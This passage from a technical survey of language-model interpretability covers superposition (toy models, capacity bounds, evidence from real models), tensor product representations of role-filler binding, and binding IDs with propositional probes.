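which for a million features in 4,096 dimensions is only about 0.4% below the random value of $1/d$. Training can, however, choose which features overlap. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that two features that are never active together don't interfere, whatever the angle between them. And *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that if features tend to occur together, a model can arrange their directions so that the overlap strengthens the correct reading. The figures in the table assume independent features, so a trained model might do better.

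Overlap also complicates the virtual weights between layers. A neuron that reads one feature will also have a small nonzero weight from every other feature whose direction overlaps with that feature's, even if the connection serves no purpose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model's circuits in general, rather than on one prompt at a time.

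### Toy models of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do learn to store features this way. Their network compresses $n$ feature values into $d$ numbers and then tries to rebuild them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the network uses the same vector to read the feature back. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises

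$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

In the first experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. Without the ReLU, it stored the five most important features orthogonally and ignored the rest, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were dense. As they became sparser, it began to store extra features along overlapping directions. The overlap affected the less important features first.

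An example with two features in one dimension shows why the ReLU matters. Suppose their directions are 1 and −1, so $h = f_1 - f_2$, and each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If only the second is active, then $h = -1$, so the reading for the first feature is −1 instead of 0, and the ReLU corrects it. The output is wrong only when both features are active, because they cancel and both outputs are 0. The expected squared error is therefore $2p^2$, compared with $p$ if the network stored one feature perfectly and always output 0 for the other. At $p = 0.01$, these errors are 0.0002 and 0.01.

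Shi and colleagues calculate that even the best linear readout would leave half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. A negative bias $b$ lets a nonlinear readout also filter out small positive interference by pushing it below zero, but it shrinks the real signals too. In a transformer, the MLPs' nonlinear functions could do this filtering.

The toy model can leave a feature out, store it in superposition or give it its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance in the two-feature case and found sharp boundaries between these outcomes.

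They also trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. Two features in opposite directions get $1/(1+1) = 1/2$ each. Three in a triangle get $1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3$ each. The trained features clustered at these values and at 3/4 (a tetrahedron), 2/5 (a pentagon) and 3/8 (a square antiprism, like a cube with its top face twisted). The features often split into small groups orthogonal to each other, so each feature interfered only with the others in its group.

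Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly specific to their model, and later work supports that. According to Shi and colleagues, a different training objective produces one large block instead of small shapes, while correlated features produce clusters and rings. The trade-off between storing more features and limiting interference seems more general than these shapes.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the same kind of network on a larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features and an average of 50 active. Narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions but still ignored the rest, even though all the features were equally common. Above a critical width they stored every feature. This width grows roughly as

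$$E \log \frac{n}{E}$$

where $E$ is the average number of active features. For these numbers the expression is about 265, though the true threshold also includes a constant factor. Well above it, doubling the width halves the loss, while doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples it.

### Storing features and computing with them

The number of dimensions a model needs depends on how it reads the features. If a decoder can search for the sparsest set of features that explains the stream, then about $k \log(n/k)$ dimensions are enough to recover any $k$ active features out of $n$, according to results from compressed sensing. But this search is slow and iterative, and a single transformer layer can't do it.

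Garg and colleagues proved that if each feature has one fixed linear readout, about $k^2 \log n$ dimensions are enough, and the number must grow almost as fast as $k^2$. Adding a bias and a nonlinear function to each readout doesn't change these bounds much. The bounds are consistent with the toy models because they apply when every combination of $k$ features must be readable, while the toy networks only have to do well on average. The two-feature network, for example, always fails when both features are active.

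With a million features and a maximum error of 0.5, the paper's construction needs about 22,000 dimensions for 10 active features and 2.2 million for 100, which is more than if every feature had its own dimension. Yet with 4,096 dimensions and 100 random active features, the *typical* error was only 0.16. A real model may therefore store many features that it reads well on most text but badly when unusual combinations of features are active.

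Computing new features is harder than storing existing ones. Shi and colleagues describe two main results, both about the logical AND of pairs of features, which recalling Michael Jordan's sport seemed to need. Hänni and colleagues showed that a layer can compute the AND of every pair among $n$ features with only about $\sqrt{n}$ neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the number of active features is fixed. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are active. To read a particular AND, a later layer averages the neurons connected to both features. But the logarithmic factors can be enormous. In a variant where each feature has its own input, the bound grows as the eighth power of $\log n$, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

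Adler and Shavit proved an upper limit for networks of width $d$ with fixed depth and precision. If such a network can be set up to compute any chosen list of ANDs, the list can contain at most about $d^2/\log d$ of them, even though the network can store exponentially many features. With 4,096 dimensions, the limit is around two million ANDs, ignoring constant factors. A network that only has to compute one particular list may not need to be as wide.

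These results concern what is possible, and it has been hard to show that training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the task accidentally included a linear mixture of the features, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixture.

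Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the experiment without the mixture. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the others. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, which penalises large mistakes more, the network used five to seven neurons for each feature, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. So training can produce computation in superposition, but whether it did in this task depended on the loss function.

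### Evidence from language models

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the idea to studies of embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh, which predate the toy models. Arora and colleagues showed that the embedding of a word with several meanings is approximately a weighted sum of one vector per meaning.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) provides the most quantitative evidence. In its toy model, when superposition was weak, how loss fell with width depended on how common the features were. When superposition was strong, loss fell roughly as $1/d$ for a wide range of feature frequencies, because the squared overlaps between feature vectors shrink at that rate.

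Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and its unembedding vector as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as $1/d$, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/d^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$. They concluded that these models are in the strong-superposition regime.

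The overlaps themselves are weak evidence because fifty thousand unembedding vectors can't all be orthogonal in a few thousand dimensions, and random vectors would also have an average squared overlap of $1/d$. The match in the loss is more interesting, but wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the fit can't isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues expect depth to account for part of the loss. They measured only the unembedding, so their results don't show how the stream stores features in the middle layers.

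The usual argument for superposition in middle layers comes from sparse autoencoders. Researchers used them to extract millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the stream has dimensions, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) considers this direct evidence of superposition. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Their caution seems right, because researchers choose the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, and several entries may describe parts of one feature. The researchers who released Gemma Scope, a large collection of these autoencoders, noted that 30 million dictionary entries wouldn't establish that there are 30 million features.

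In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried a more direct test. If a model computes in superposition, small errors from interference would build up over many layers unless something removed them. The model should therefore suppress small disturbances in arbitrary directions but respond to changes along real feature directions.

They rotated the stream at layer 2 towards a chosen direction and measured how far the stream near the end of the model moved. It barely changed at first, then changed quickly beyond some angle. For each pair of directions, such as one for wealth and one for gender, they compared the angle needed along each direction with the angle needed along mixtures of the two. They summarised the result with an exponent $p$ from the formula

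$$\left(\frac{a}{a_0}\right)^p + \left(\frac{b}{b_0}\right)^p = 1$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of the two directions in a mixture that just crosses the threshold, and $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the amounts needed for each one alone. If $p = 2$, the pure directions aren't special. If $p$ is greater than 2, the model is more sensitive to them than to their mixtures.

For directions built from contrasting prompts ("He ran home" and "She ran home"), $p$ was about 2.3 across six models from different families. It was between 2 and 2.3 for directions from a sparse autoencoder and from a method that searches for sensitive directions, and about 2 for random directions and the stream's main axes of variation.

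The consistency across models is impressive, but the effect is small. With $p = 2.3$, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure direction to have the same effect. The test also doesn't count features, so a model with fewer features than dimensions could produce the same result if it applied a threshold to each one. The experiment therefore supports the idea that some directions are special, which superposition predicts, but it doesn't show that there are more of them than dimensions.

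Several other findings that people cite for superposition could also occur without it:

| Finding | How it could occur without superposition |
|---|---|
| Neurons respond to several unrelated things | Rotating orthogonal features away from the neuron axes has this effect. Lecomte and colleagues found that random initialisation can cause it too, even when every feature could have its own neuron. |
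| A neuron's or direction's top examples share a pattern | Bolukbasi and colleagues found such patterns about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. |
| Probes and steering vectors work | They need only linear features, which may be fewer than the dimensions. |
| A probe can read the AND of two features | Hänni and colleagues showed that suitable random MLPs already make all pairwise ANDs readable. |

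### Features that need more than one dimension

So far we have treated each feature as a single direction with a strength, but some don't fit this description. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found language models representing days of the week, months and years as circles in two-dimensional subspaces. Patching those subspaces changed the models' answers on two simple tasks, so the models use them. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model represents its running count of a line's length as a position along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace.

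These could also be ordinary one-dimensional features in a special arrangement. For example, Monday to Sunday could be seven features whose directions form a circle, and toy models trained on correlated features do produce rings. *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers*, an informal summary of researchers' working assumptions, accepts both descriptions. The choice between them matters if a later layer uses the whole circle, for example to count forward from one day to another, because a list of seven separate features leaves out the order of the days.

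What counts as a feature also affects how many there are. GPT-2 Small's position embeddings use about four dimensions, and three of them form a helix. A sparse autoencoder cuts this helix into many segments and gives each its own dictionary entry. The embeddings could count as one curved feature, four linear ones or dozens of segments, and only the last count exceeds the number of dimensions they use. Curved features therefore make a large dictionary weaker evidence for superposition, but they don't refute it, because many low-dimensional subspaces can overlap just as single directions can.

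### Features spread over layers

Another objection is that a model may build a feature gradually over several layers. A method that examines one layer could then miss a half-built feature, and adding up the counts from several layers would count the same feature more than once. Writes persist in the stream, so a feature may well keep roughly the same direction after it first appears, but later layers can change or erase it. One response is to train crosscoders on several layers at once. This objection matters more for counts across a whole model than for whether the stream at one layer can hold more features than dimensions.

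### What counts as a feature?

The most basic problem is that researchers don't agree on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and preferred to define features as the properties that would each get their own neuron in a sufficiently large model. This definition fits their toy networks, where the experimenters choose the features, but it is hard to check in a real model.

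A looser definition makes superposition trivial. If a two-dimensional stream stores the values $x$ and $y$, a linear readout can also recover $x + y$, $x - y$ and infinitely many other combinations without error. If each combination counted as a feature, two dimensions would hold infinitely many features, although the stream contains only two independent values.

Garg and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining features as functions of the text that exist independently of any model. The question then applies to a specific list of features, such as whether the text is about dogs or whether it is a question. A strong test of superposition would use a list with more features than the stream has dimensions, make sure that none is just a combination of the others, and recover them all with one decoder. None of these studies has done this for the middle layers of a language model.

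## Are features stored as a list of concepts or as bound role-filler pairs?

"The doctor treats the nurse" and "the nurse treats the doctor" contain the same concepts. If the stream at the end of each sentence were just the sum of the vectors for "doctor", "treats" and "nurse", it would be identical for both sentences, and later layers could not recover who treated whom. The *binding problem*, as cognitive scientists call it, is how a network can record which pieces of information belong together.

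The positions in a structure are its *roles*, and the items that occupy them are its *fillers*. Here the roles are agent (who acts) and patient (who is acted on), and the fillers are the doctor and the nurse.

Adding a vector for each role doesn't solve the problem. Let "doctor" and "agent" both be (1, 0), and "nurse" and "patient" both be (0, 1). We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. In either sentence, the fillers add up to (1, 1), and adding the roles brings the total to (2, 2). The sum shows that a doctor, a nurse, an agent and a patient are present, but not whether the doctor or the nurse is the agent.

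### Binding by multiplication

In 1990, Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed multiplying each filler by its role before adding. The *outer product* of a filler $f$ and a role $r$ is a matrix that contains every product of one number from $f$ and one from $r$. A *tensor product representation* (TPR) is the sum of these matrices:

$$T = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top$$

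The two sentences now have different codes:

$$\text{doctor treats nurse: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{nurse treats doctor: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Getting a filler back out is called *unbinding*. It requires a vector $u_j$ whose dot product is 1 with role $j$ and 0 with every other role. Multiplying the matrix by this vector removes all the other pairs:

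$$T u_j = \sum_i f_i (r_i \cdot u_j) = f_j$$

In the example, the unbinding vector for "agent" is (1, 0). Multiplying the first matrix by it gives (1, 0), the doctor, and multiplying the second gives (0, 1), the nurse.

The roles don't have to be orthogonal, since overlapping directions can still be read exactly, as with "cat" and "happy". But they must be *linearly independent*, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose we add a third role, "recipient", with the vector (1, 1). Any vector that gives 1 for "agent" and 0 for "patient" also gives 1 for "recipient", so reading the agent returns the agent's and recipient's fillers added together. Exact unbinding therefore needs at least as many role dimensions as roles. With fewer, unbinding can still work approximately, with interference like that between features in superposition.

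### A bound code is also a sum

A TPR is a matrix and the stream is a vector, so researchers who look for TPRs in a model flatten the matrix into a list of numbers and apply a learned linear map $W$ and a constant $b$:

$$h = W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^\top\Big) + b = \sum_i M_{r_i} f_i + b$$

The second form follows because, for a fixed role, the product is linear in the filler. Each role $r$ therefore has its own matrix $M_r$, which maps any filler to the vector for that filler in that role.

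This makes a TPR a sum of vectors, one for each role-filler pair, so it is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. A plain list of features can also distinguish the two sentences if it has one direction for "doctor as agent" and another for "doctor as patient". So the two ideas in this section's title differ over whether the model builds the vectors for pairs out of reusable parts or stores each one separately, as an *atomic* feature.

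Suppose "teacher" has the filler vector (1, 1), the sum of the vectors for "doctor" and "nurse". In a tensor product representation (TPR), the vector for "teacher as agent" must then be the sum of those for "doctor as agent" and "nurse as agent". The same must hold for "patient", so someone who had only seen teachers as agents could predict the vector for "teacher as patient". They could not do this with atomic features, because the other vectors would not constrain that one.

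The prediction depends on the fillers sharing dimensions. If "doctor", "nurse" and "teacher" each had its own dimension, $W$ could assign any vector to each of the six pairs, making the TPR equivalent to an atomic list.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that atomic pairs are unlikely in a language model because the model would need a separate feature for every word in every position. The bigger difficulty is learning these features, since the model would have to learn each pair from its own examples, and later layers would have to learn separately what to do with each one. Lack of space isn't a convincing objection, because 50,000 words in 20 roles make a million pairs, which superposition could accommodate.

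### Fitting a tensor product to sentences

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether real models' vectors have this form. They trained *tensor product encoders*, which take a sentence's role-filler pairs as input and learn filler vectors, role vectors, $W$ and $b$ so that the formula above approximates the model's vector for that sentence as closely as possible.

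Every sentence had the form "the linguist will see the chef." Both nouns came from a list of 77 occupations and the verb from a list of five, which makes 29,645 sentences. The encoders had to approximate the single vector that each of three embedding models produced for the whole sentence, and the final-layer vector that each of three language models produced at the full stop.

On sentences not used in training, the encoders reproduced 90% to 94% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors ($R^2$). The figures for the language models were lower, at 64% for OLMo-2-13B, 71% for Qwen3-8B and 74% for GPT-OSS-20B. Zhang and McCoy suggest this is because language models aren't trained specifically to summarise a sentence in the vector at its full stop.

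They then used the fitted encoders to build four standard interpretability tools without training them:

- **Analogies.** In an additive code, changing the subject from "doctor" to "lawyer" shifts the vector by the same amount in every sentence. Shifts calculated from the encoders worked at least as well as shifts measured between the models' own vectors.
- **Probes.** A probe for the subject has to undo $W$, multiply by the unbinding vector for "subject" and find the closest filler. For EmbeddingGemma, the probe built this way was 100% accurate, about the same as a trained one. For ModernBERT it was 90% accurate, compared with 99% for a trained probe.
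- **Sparse autoencoders.** These had 159 features, one for each pair of a word and a role, and reproduced 96% of the variation on average.
- **Patches.** To make a language model act as if the subject were "linguist" instead of "actor", they changed its activations by the difference between the two pairs' vectors. Across layers and positions, the effects almost exactly matched those of ordinary patching, with a correlation above 0.999 in all three language models.

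The autoencoders score 98% or more for the language models, compared with 64% to 74% for the encoders. These scores are compatible because an autoencoder receives the model's actual vector and can give each feature any strength, whereas an encoder receives only the words. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the TPR captures the variation the encoders miss.

The patching result is good evidence that the models use whatever these pair vectors describe. But neither the patches nor the other three tools show that the pairs share parts. A list of 159 atomic features predicts the same analogies, because changing the subject from doctor to lawyer replaces "doctor as subject" with "lawyer as subject" in every sentence. The list can also supply the same patches.

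The encoders were large enough to be such a list. The sentences contain 82 different fillers (77 nouns and five verbs). The encoders for the embedding models and for patching had 128 filler dimensions, and those for the full stops had 256. All had four role dimensions for three roles. Every filler and role could therefore have had its own dimension, so a good fit alone shows that the pairs' contributions add up, but not that they share anything.

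The role labels are uncertain too. Zhang and McCoy specified the roles by hand and used a single template, in which the subject is always the second word. The role they label "subject" could therefore be "second word" or "first noun" instead.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) shows that a probe's good fit can reveal little about how features are stored. It studies OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had found that linear probes can read the board from the model's activations using 192 directions, one for each combination of the 64 squares and three states (empty, the current player's piece or the opponent's). Lee and colleagues replaced these with a probe that has one vector per square and one per state. It was 99% accurate with 42%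 fewer parameters than the linear probes.

Lee and colleagues also built a code with no shared parts, in which each of the 192 pairs has its own random vector and a board is the sum of 64 of them. The same kind of probe was 99% accurate on that code as well. The geometry of the square vectors was more informative. The distance between two squares on the board, in rows and columns, explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the random code. So OthelloGPT's directions have some shared structure, although Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model represents the board as a tensor product representation (TPR).

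### Pairs the encoder has never seen

A better test is to leave some pairs out of the encoder's training data. If "coach as subject" is an atomic feature, the encoder can't learn it from sentences with coaches as objects.

Zhang and McCoy tried this with the three embedding models. They removed every sentence with any of seven nouns as subject or any of seven other nouns as object, trained new encoders on the rest, and tested them on the 5,145 sentences that contained at least one held-out noun-role pair. The average $R^2$ was 0.951, compared with 0.973 for new sentences made of familiar pairs. An encoder with 128 filler dimensions did not have to generalise like this, so the result is evidence that the embedding models reuse something about a noun when it changes roles.

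The sentence test is weaker evidence for binding. A plain sum of word vectors would pass it perfectly, because "coach" would contribute the same vector as subject or object. The embedding models aren't plain sums, since probes can distinguish their subjects from their objects. But if most of a noun's contribution is the same in both roles, an encoder could score highly without predicting the part that depends on the role. The test also left out the language models, which had the poorer fits.

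McCoy and colleagues ran a version that avoids both problems. Their method, DISCOVER, applies the same kind of encoder to the vectors at full stops in seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-20B. They checked whether the encoder's vector contained the right words in the right order, rather than measuring $R^2$. They trained a separate small transformer to reconstruct the sentence from a language model's real vector, then gave it the encoder's vector instead.

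Suppose a list of five nouns contains three hidden pairs. Even if the encoder's vector shows which nouns are present, a decoder without reusable roles can only place the two familiar nouns correctly and guess the order of the other three, so it will be right one time in 3! = 6. In general, the best possible score without shared structure is $1/n!$ for $n$ hidden pairs. With one hidden pair this is 100%, because only one place is left, so the test is only informative with two or more.

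The encoders did substantially better than this baseline for all seven models, on both five-word lists and two-clause sentences. This result is the best evidence here that language models build pairs from reusable parts, because neither atomic pairs nor a plain sum of words could produce it. McCoy and colleagues also tried the method on artificial models whose structure they knew, and it generalised when those models bound roles and fillers systematically and failed when they didn't.

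These tests withheld pairs from the encoder but not from the language model, which could have been trained on the same combinations many times. This matters because neural networks often handle new combinations badly. For example, Kim and Linzen found that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional vectors only for combinations in their training data. Shared structure in those vectors therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can handle a new pair.

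### What roles do models use?

Researchers must choose the roles for DISCOVER in advance, so McCoy and colleagues compared several options. For lists, the best roles combined a word's distance from the start with its distance from the end. Using the preceding word as the role worked much worse, even though it gave the encoder 301 roles instead of 12, so the good fits don't come merely from having more parameters.

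For sentences with varied grammar, the same position-based roles did much better than grammatical roles. So the vector at the full stop seems to encode word order more than syntax, and the "subject" role in Zhang and McCoy's language models may well be a position in the sentence.

The decoder was trained only on real vectors, yet it reconstructed 71% of these sentences from the real vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96% from the encoder's approximations. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the model's own structure is a noisy version of a TPR and that the encoder removes the noise. This is plausible, but the encoder also has an advantage because it computes its vector from the correct words and roles. The result does show that the decoder had learned to rely on structure that the encoder reproduces.

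To test what the language model itself uses, which a separate decoder can't show, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS do six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They replaced its vectors for the input, at every layer and position, with the encoder's approximations, but kept the original vectors for the fixed wording of each task. With the best roles, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. Those roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and each position's vector had to include role-filler pairs for all the earlier tokens as well as its own.

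They also edited individual pairs. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the pair for 3 with one for 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 98% of the time. They also moved "polite" from the object to the subject by subtracting it in the object role and adding it in the subject role. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90%.

Editing only the vector at the filler word was usually enough to change the filler. Changing a role worked much less well without also editing the vectors at other positions. A word's identity therefore seems to be stored mostly at the word itself, while information about structure is spread over the text. GPT-OSS doesn't add position vectors to the stream, so the edits can't simply have changed a built-in position code.

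As with patching, a list of atomic concepts could produce the same edits, so the claim that pairs share parts still depends on the test with hidden pairs. In that test, GPT-OSS's encoders clearly beat the baseline on every task except arithmetic.

Whether a network binds concepts to roles also depends on its task. McCoy and colleagues trained small networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. A code that gave every letter the same role, which amounts to an unordered list of concepts, approximated these networks poorly. The same code worked well for networks trained to put the letters in alphabetical order, a task that makes the original order irrelevant.

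### Why a role probe may not transfer

If roles are reusable, we might expect a linear probe that learns to tell agents from patients using doctors and nurses to work for drivers and passengers too. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the last token of a sentence in three models. Probes on the full residual stream identified a chosen noun's role about 98% of the time within familiar pairs of nouns, but only 28% of the time on a new pair, where chance is 50%. Even within familiar pairs, probes on J-space, a small part of the stream linked to vocabulary tokens, did barely better than chance.

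This looks like evidence against shared roles, but a TPR doesn't predict that such a probe will transfer. The difference between the codes for "the doctor treats the nurse" and its reverse is

$$(f_{\text{doctor}} - f_{\text{nurse}})(r_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{patient}})^\top$$

The second factor would be the same for a driver and a passenger, but the first would differ. If the difference between "driver" and "passenger" is orthogonal to the difference between "doctor" and "nurse", the old probe gives no information about the new pair. If it points the opposite way, the probe gives the wrong answer. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the below-chance score to the design of the test. To settle the matter, a probe would have to take the noun as an input and predict that noun's role.

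### Attention as soft binding

None of these experiments shows how a transformer creates bound pairs. McCoy and colleagues say they aren't claiming that models compute outer products. One possible mechanism comes from *vector symbolic architectures* (VSAs), a family of methods for storing structures in vectors of fixed length. VSAs add up bound pairs, as a TPR does, but their binding operation returns a vector no longer than its inputs. For example, multiplying the role (1, −1, 1, −1) by the filler (1, 1, −1, −1), number by number, gives (1, −1, −1, 1), and multiplying by the role again recovers the filler. When a vector stores several pairs, the other pairs add noise to the recovered filler.

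Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, interprets attention as an approximate version of this. A token's key represents its role and its value represents the filler. The query specifies which role to look up, and the residual stream adds up the results. The comparison is exact if we leave out the softmax and use the raw scores as weights, because a head's output is then

$$\sum_j v_j (k_j \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big) q$$

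The matrix in brackets is a TPR with values as fillers and keys as roles, and the query unbinds it. Because of the softmax, the head returns a weighted mix of values. If the doctor's key matches the query with a score of 4 and the nurse's has a score of 0, the mix is 98% the doctor's value and 2% the nurse's. If the scores are 1 and 0, it is 73% and 27%.

Dhayalkar acknowledges an "approximation gap" between this account and real models. Keys aren't perfectly orthogonal, many heads do several jobs at once, attention is often spread over many tokens, and mixing context across layers blurs which filler belongs to which role. Dhayalkar suggests that such failures could explain why language models sometimes confuse variables. The paper is a conceptual synthesis, so this proposal still needs to be tested.

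The account also doesn't explain how bound pairs get into single vectors, where McCoy and colleagues found them. The matrix in the formula is spread over the tokens of the text. A head writes an average of values, which doesn't automatically include the role that selected them. After a lookup for the agent, the stream might contain "doctor" with no sign that the doctor was the agent.

Separate heads could solve this. If one head always fetches the agent and another the patient, they write

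$$W_{OV}^{(1)} x_{\text{doctor}} + W_{OV}^{(2)} x_{\text{nurse}}$$

where $x$ is the stream at each noun and each $W_{OV}$ is a head's output-value circuit. This has the same form as the TPR with one matrix per role, so two ordinary heads could produce a bound code without ever computing an outer product. It would only work for roles that have heads of their own. In a story where several people each own something, the pairings are new every time, and researchers have proposed other mechanisms for those, such as temporary tags called binding IDs and pointers to earlier positions.

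## How does a model keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity?

To answer "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Where does Bob live?", a model has to use pairings that exist only in this text. It could pack both pairs into one vector, as a tensor product representation (TPR) does. But a transformer has a separate stream at every token, so it can also keep "Bob" and "Rome" in their own streams and mark both with the same temporary tag. Attention can then retrieve the city whose tag matches Bob's.

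### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, named these tags *binding IDs*. They proposed that the model simply adds them to the stream:

$$x_{\text{entity}} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad x_{\text{attribute}} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f_E(e)$ represents the entity (the person), $f_A(a)$ represents the attribute (the city), and $k$ is the number of the pair, starting from 0. So "Bob" carries the tag $b_E(1)$ and "Rome" carries $b_A(1)$. The two tags can be different vectors, as long as later layers can match them.

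To test this, Feng and Steinhardt had to swap the tags without changing the people or places. They couldn't observe a tag on its own, so they estimated the difference between two tags by taking the average activation for the second person over 500 samples and subtracting the average for the first. The names' contributions should cancel, leaving $b_E(1) - b_E(0)$. Adding this difference to Alice's activations and subtracting it from Bob's should make the model answer "Paris" for Bob.

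The test used LLaMA-30B and a slightly harder prompt that gives countries ("Alice lives in the capital city of France") and asks for their capitals. Accuracy here means agreement with the original text.

| Tags swapped | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

There were only two possible answers, so an accuracy near zero means the model almost always gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original answers because each person again shared a tag with the right country. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

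Feng and Steinhardt also changed the activations' apparent positions. LLaMA encodes position inside its attention layers, so they could move the two people's positions past each other without altering the activation vectors. The model's answers barely changed, so the lookup seems to follow the tags rather than the current positions.

The tags also transferred between tasks. On prompts with three pairs, LLaMA scored 88% when the researchers replaced its tags with ones estimated from the same task, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 30% with no tags. Tags from prompts like "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave 87%, so tags don't just mark which sentence a word is in. Mixtures of tags also worked, unless the two tags in a prompt were too similar, in which case the model guessed.

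Models don't always use binding IDs, though. Feng and Steinhardt found that in a multiple-choice task, Tulu-13B stored each option's letter and meaning together at the option's last tokens. This is closer to storing a bound pair in one vector.

### Tags that record order

In the running prompt, Bob's tag could mean "the second person" or could be an arbitrary label. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found evidence that such tags encode order. They gave Llama2-7B lists of seven objects in boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and asked what one box contained. They then looked for the main directions of variation in the stream at the box's label in the question. In the middle layers, one direction tracked the order of the boxes in the list.

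Moving the activation for Box Z along this direction changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", then to "map" and later objects. Some steps repeated or skipped an object, apparently because each place in the order covers a range of values. To separate order from token position, Dai and colleagues also added filler words to the start of some prompts, which shifted the tokens without changing the order of the boxes.

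This is compatible with the finding that moving activations has little effect. Order determines the tag when the model first reads a pair, and the tag stays with the vector when an experimenter moves it.

One number isn't enough to identify an attribute if each person has several, as in "Alice was born in Oslo and lives in Paris. Bob was born in Cairo and lives in Rome." Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts like this in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*. Two directions in the residual stream at each attribute formed a grid, with the entity's number along one axis and the relation's number along the other. "Rome" would be in the cell for the second person and the second relation.

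They moved attributes' activations around this grid and found that an attribute's logit was highest when its activation was in its own cell. Disturbing the activations within the grid's subspace sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing a random subspace had little or no effect.

### Decoding who lives where

If a person's tag and a city's tag match, it should be possible to read the pairing directly from the stream. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, looked for a matrix $H$ that measures the match, so that

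$$b_E(k)^\top H\, b_A(k')$$

is large only when $k = k'$. They first erased the binding in a two-person prompt by moving both people's tags to their midpoint and doing the same for the places. The model then had to guess. Next, they considered small changes $x$ to Alice's activations and $y$ to those of her country, with the opposite changes for Bob and his. If $x$ and $y$ match, the changes restore the binding and the average probability of a correct answer, $F(x,y)$, rises above 50%. The matrix $H$ is the mixed second derivative of $F$, which measures how much a change in one direction alters the effect of a change in the other.

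In Tulu-2-13B, 50 of the stream's 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap bindings. The same dimensions also swapped bindings involving a third person, although $H$ came from prompts with only two people.

A *propositional probe* combines this matrix with ordinary linear probes that detect names, countries, jobs and foods at each token. It assigns each attribute to the name with the best-matching tag. Feng and colleagues tested it on texts that give three facts about each of two people. The probe recovered all six facts in 97% of simple templated texts, 55% of short stories and 26% of Spanish translations. Asking the model directly worked better, at 100%, 93% and 40%. Some of the probe's failures were not binding errors. In Spanish, for example, the food probe found the right foods only 58% of the time.

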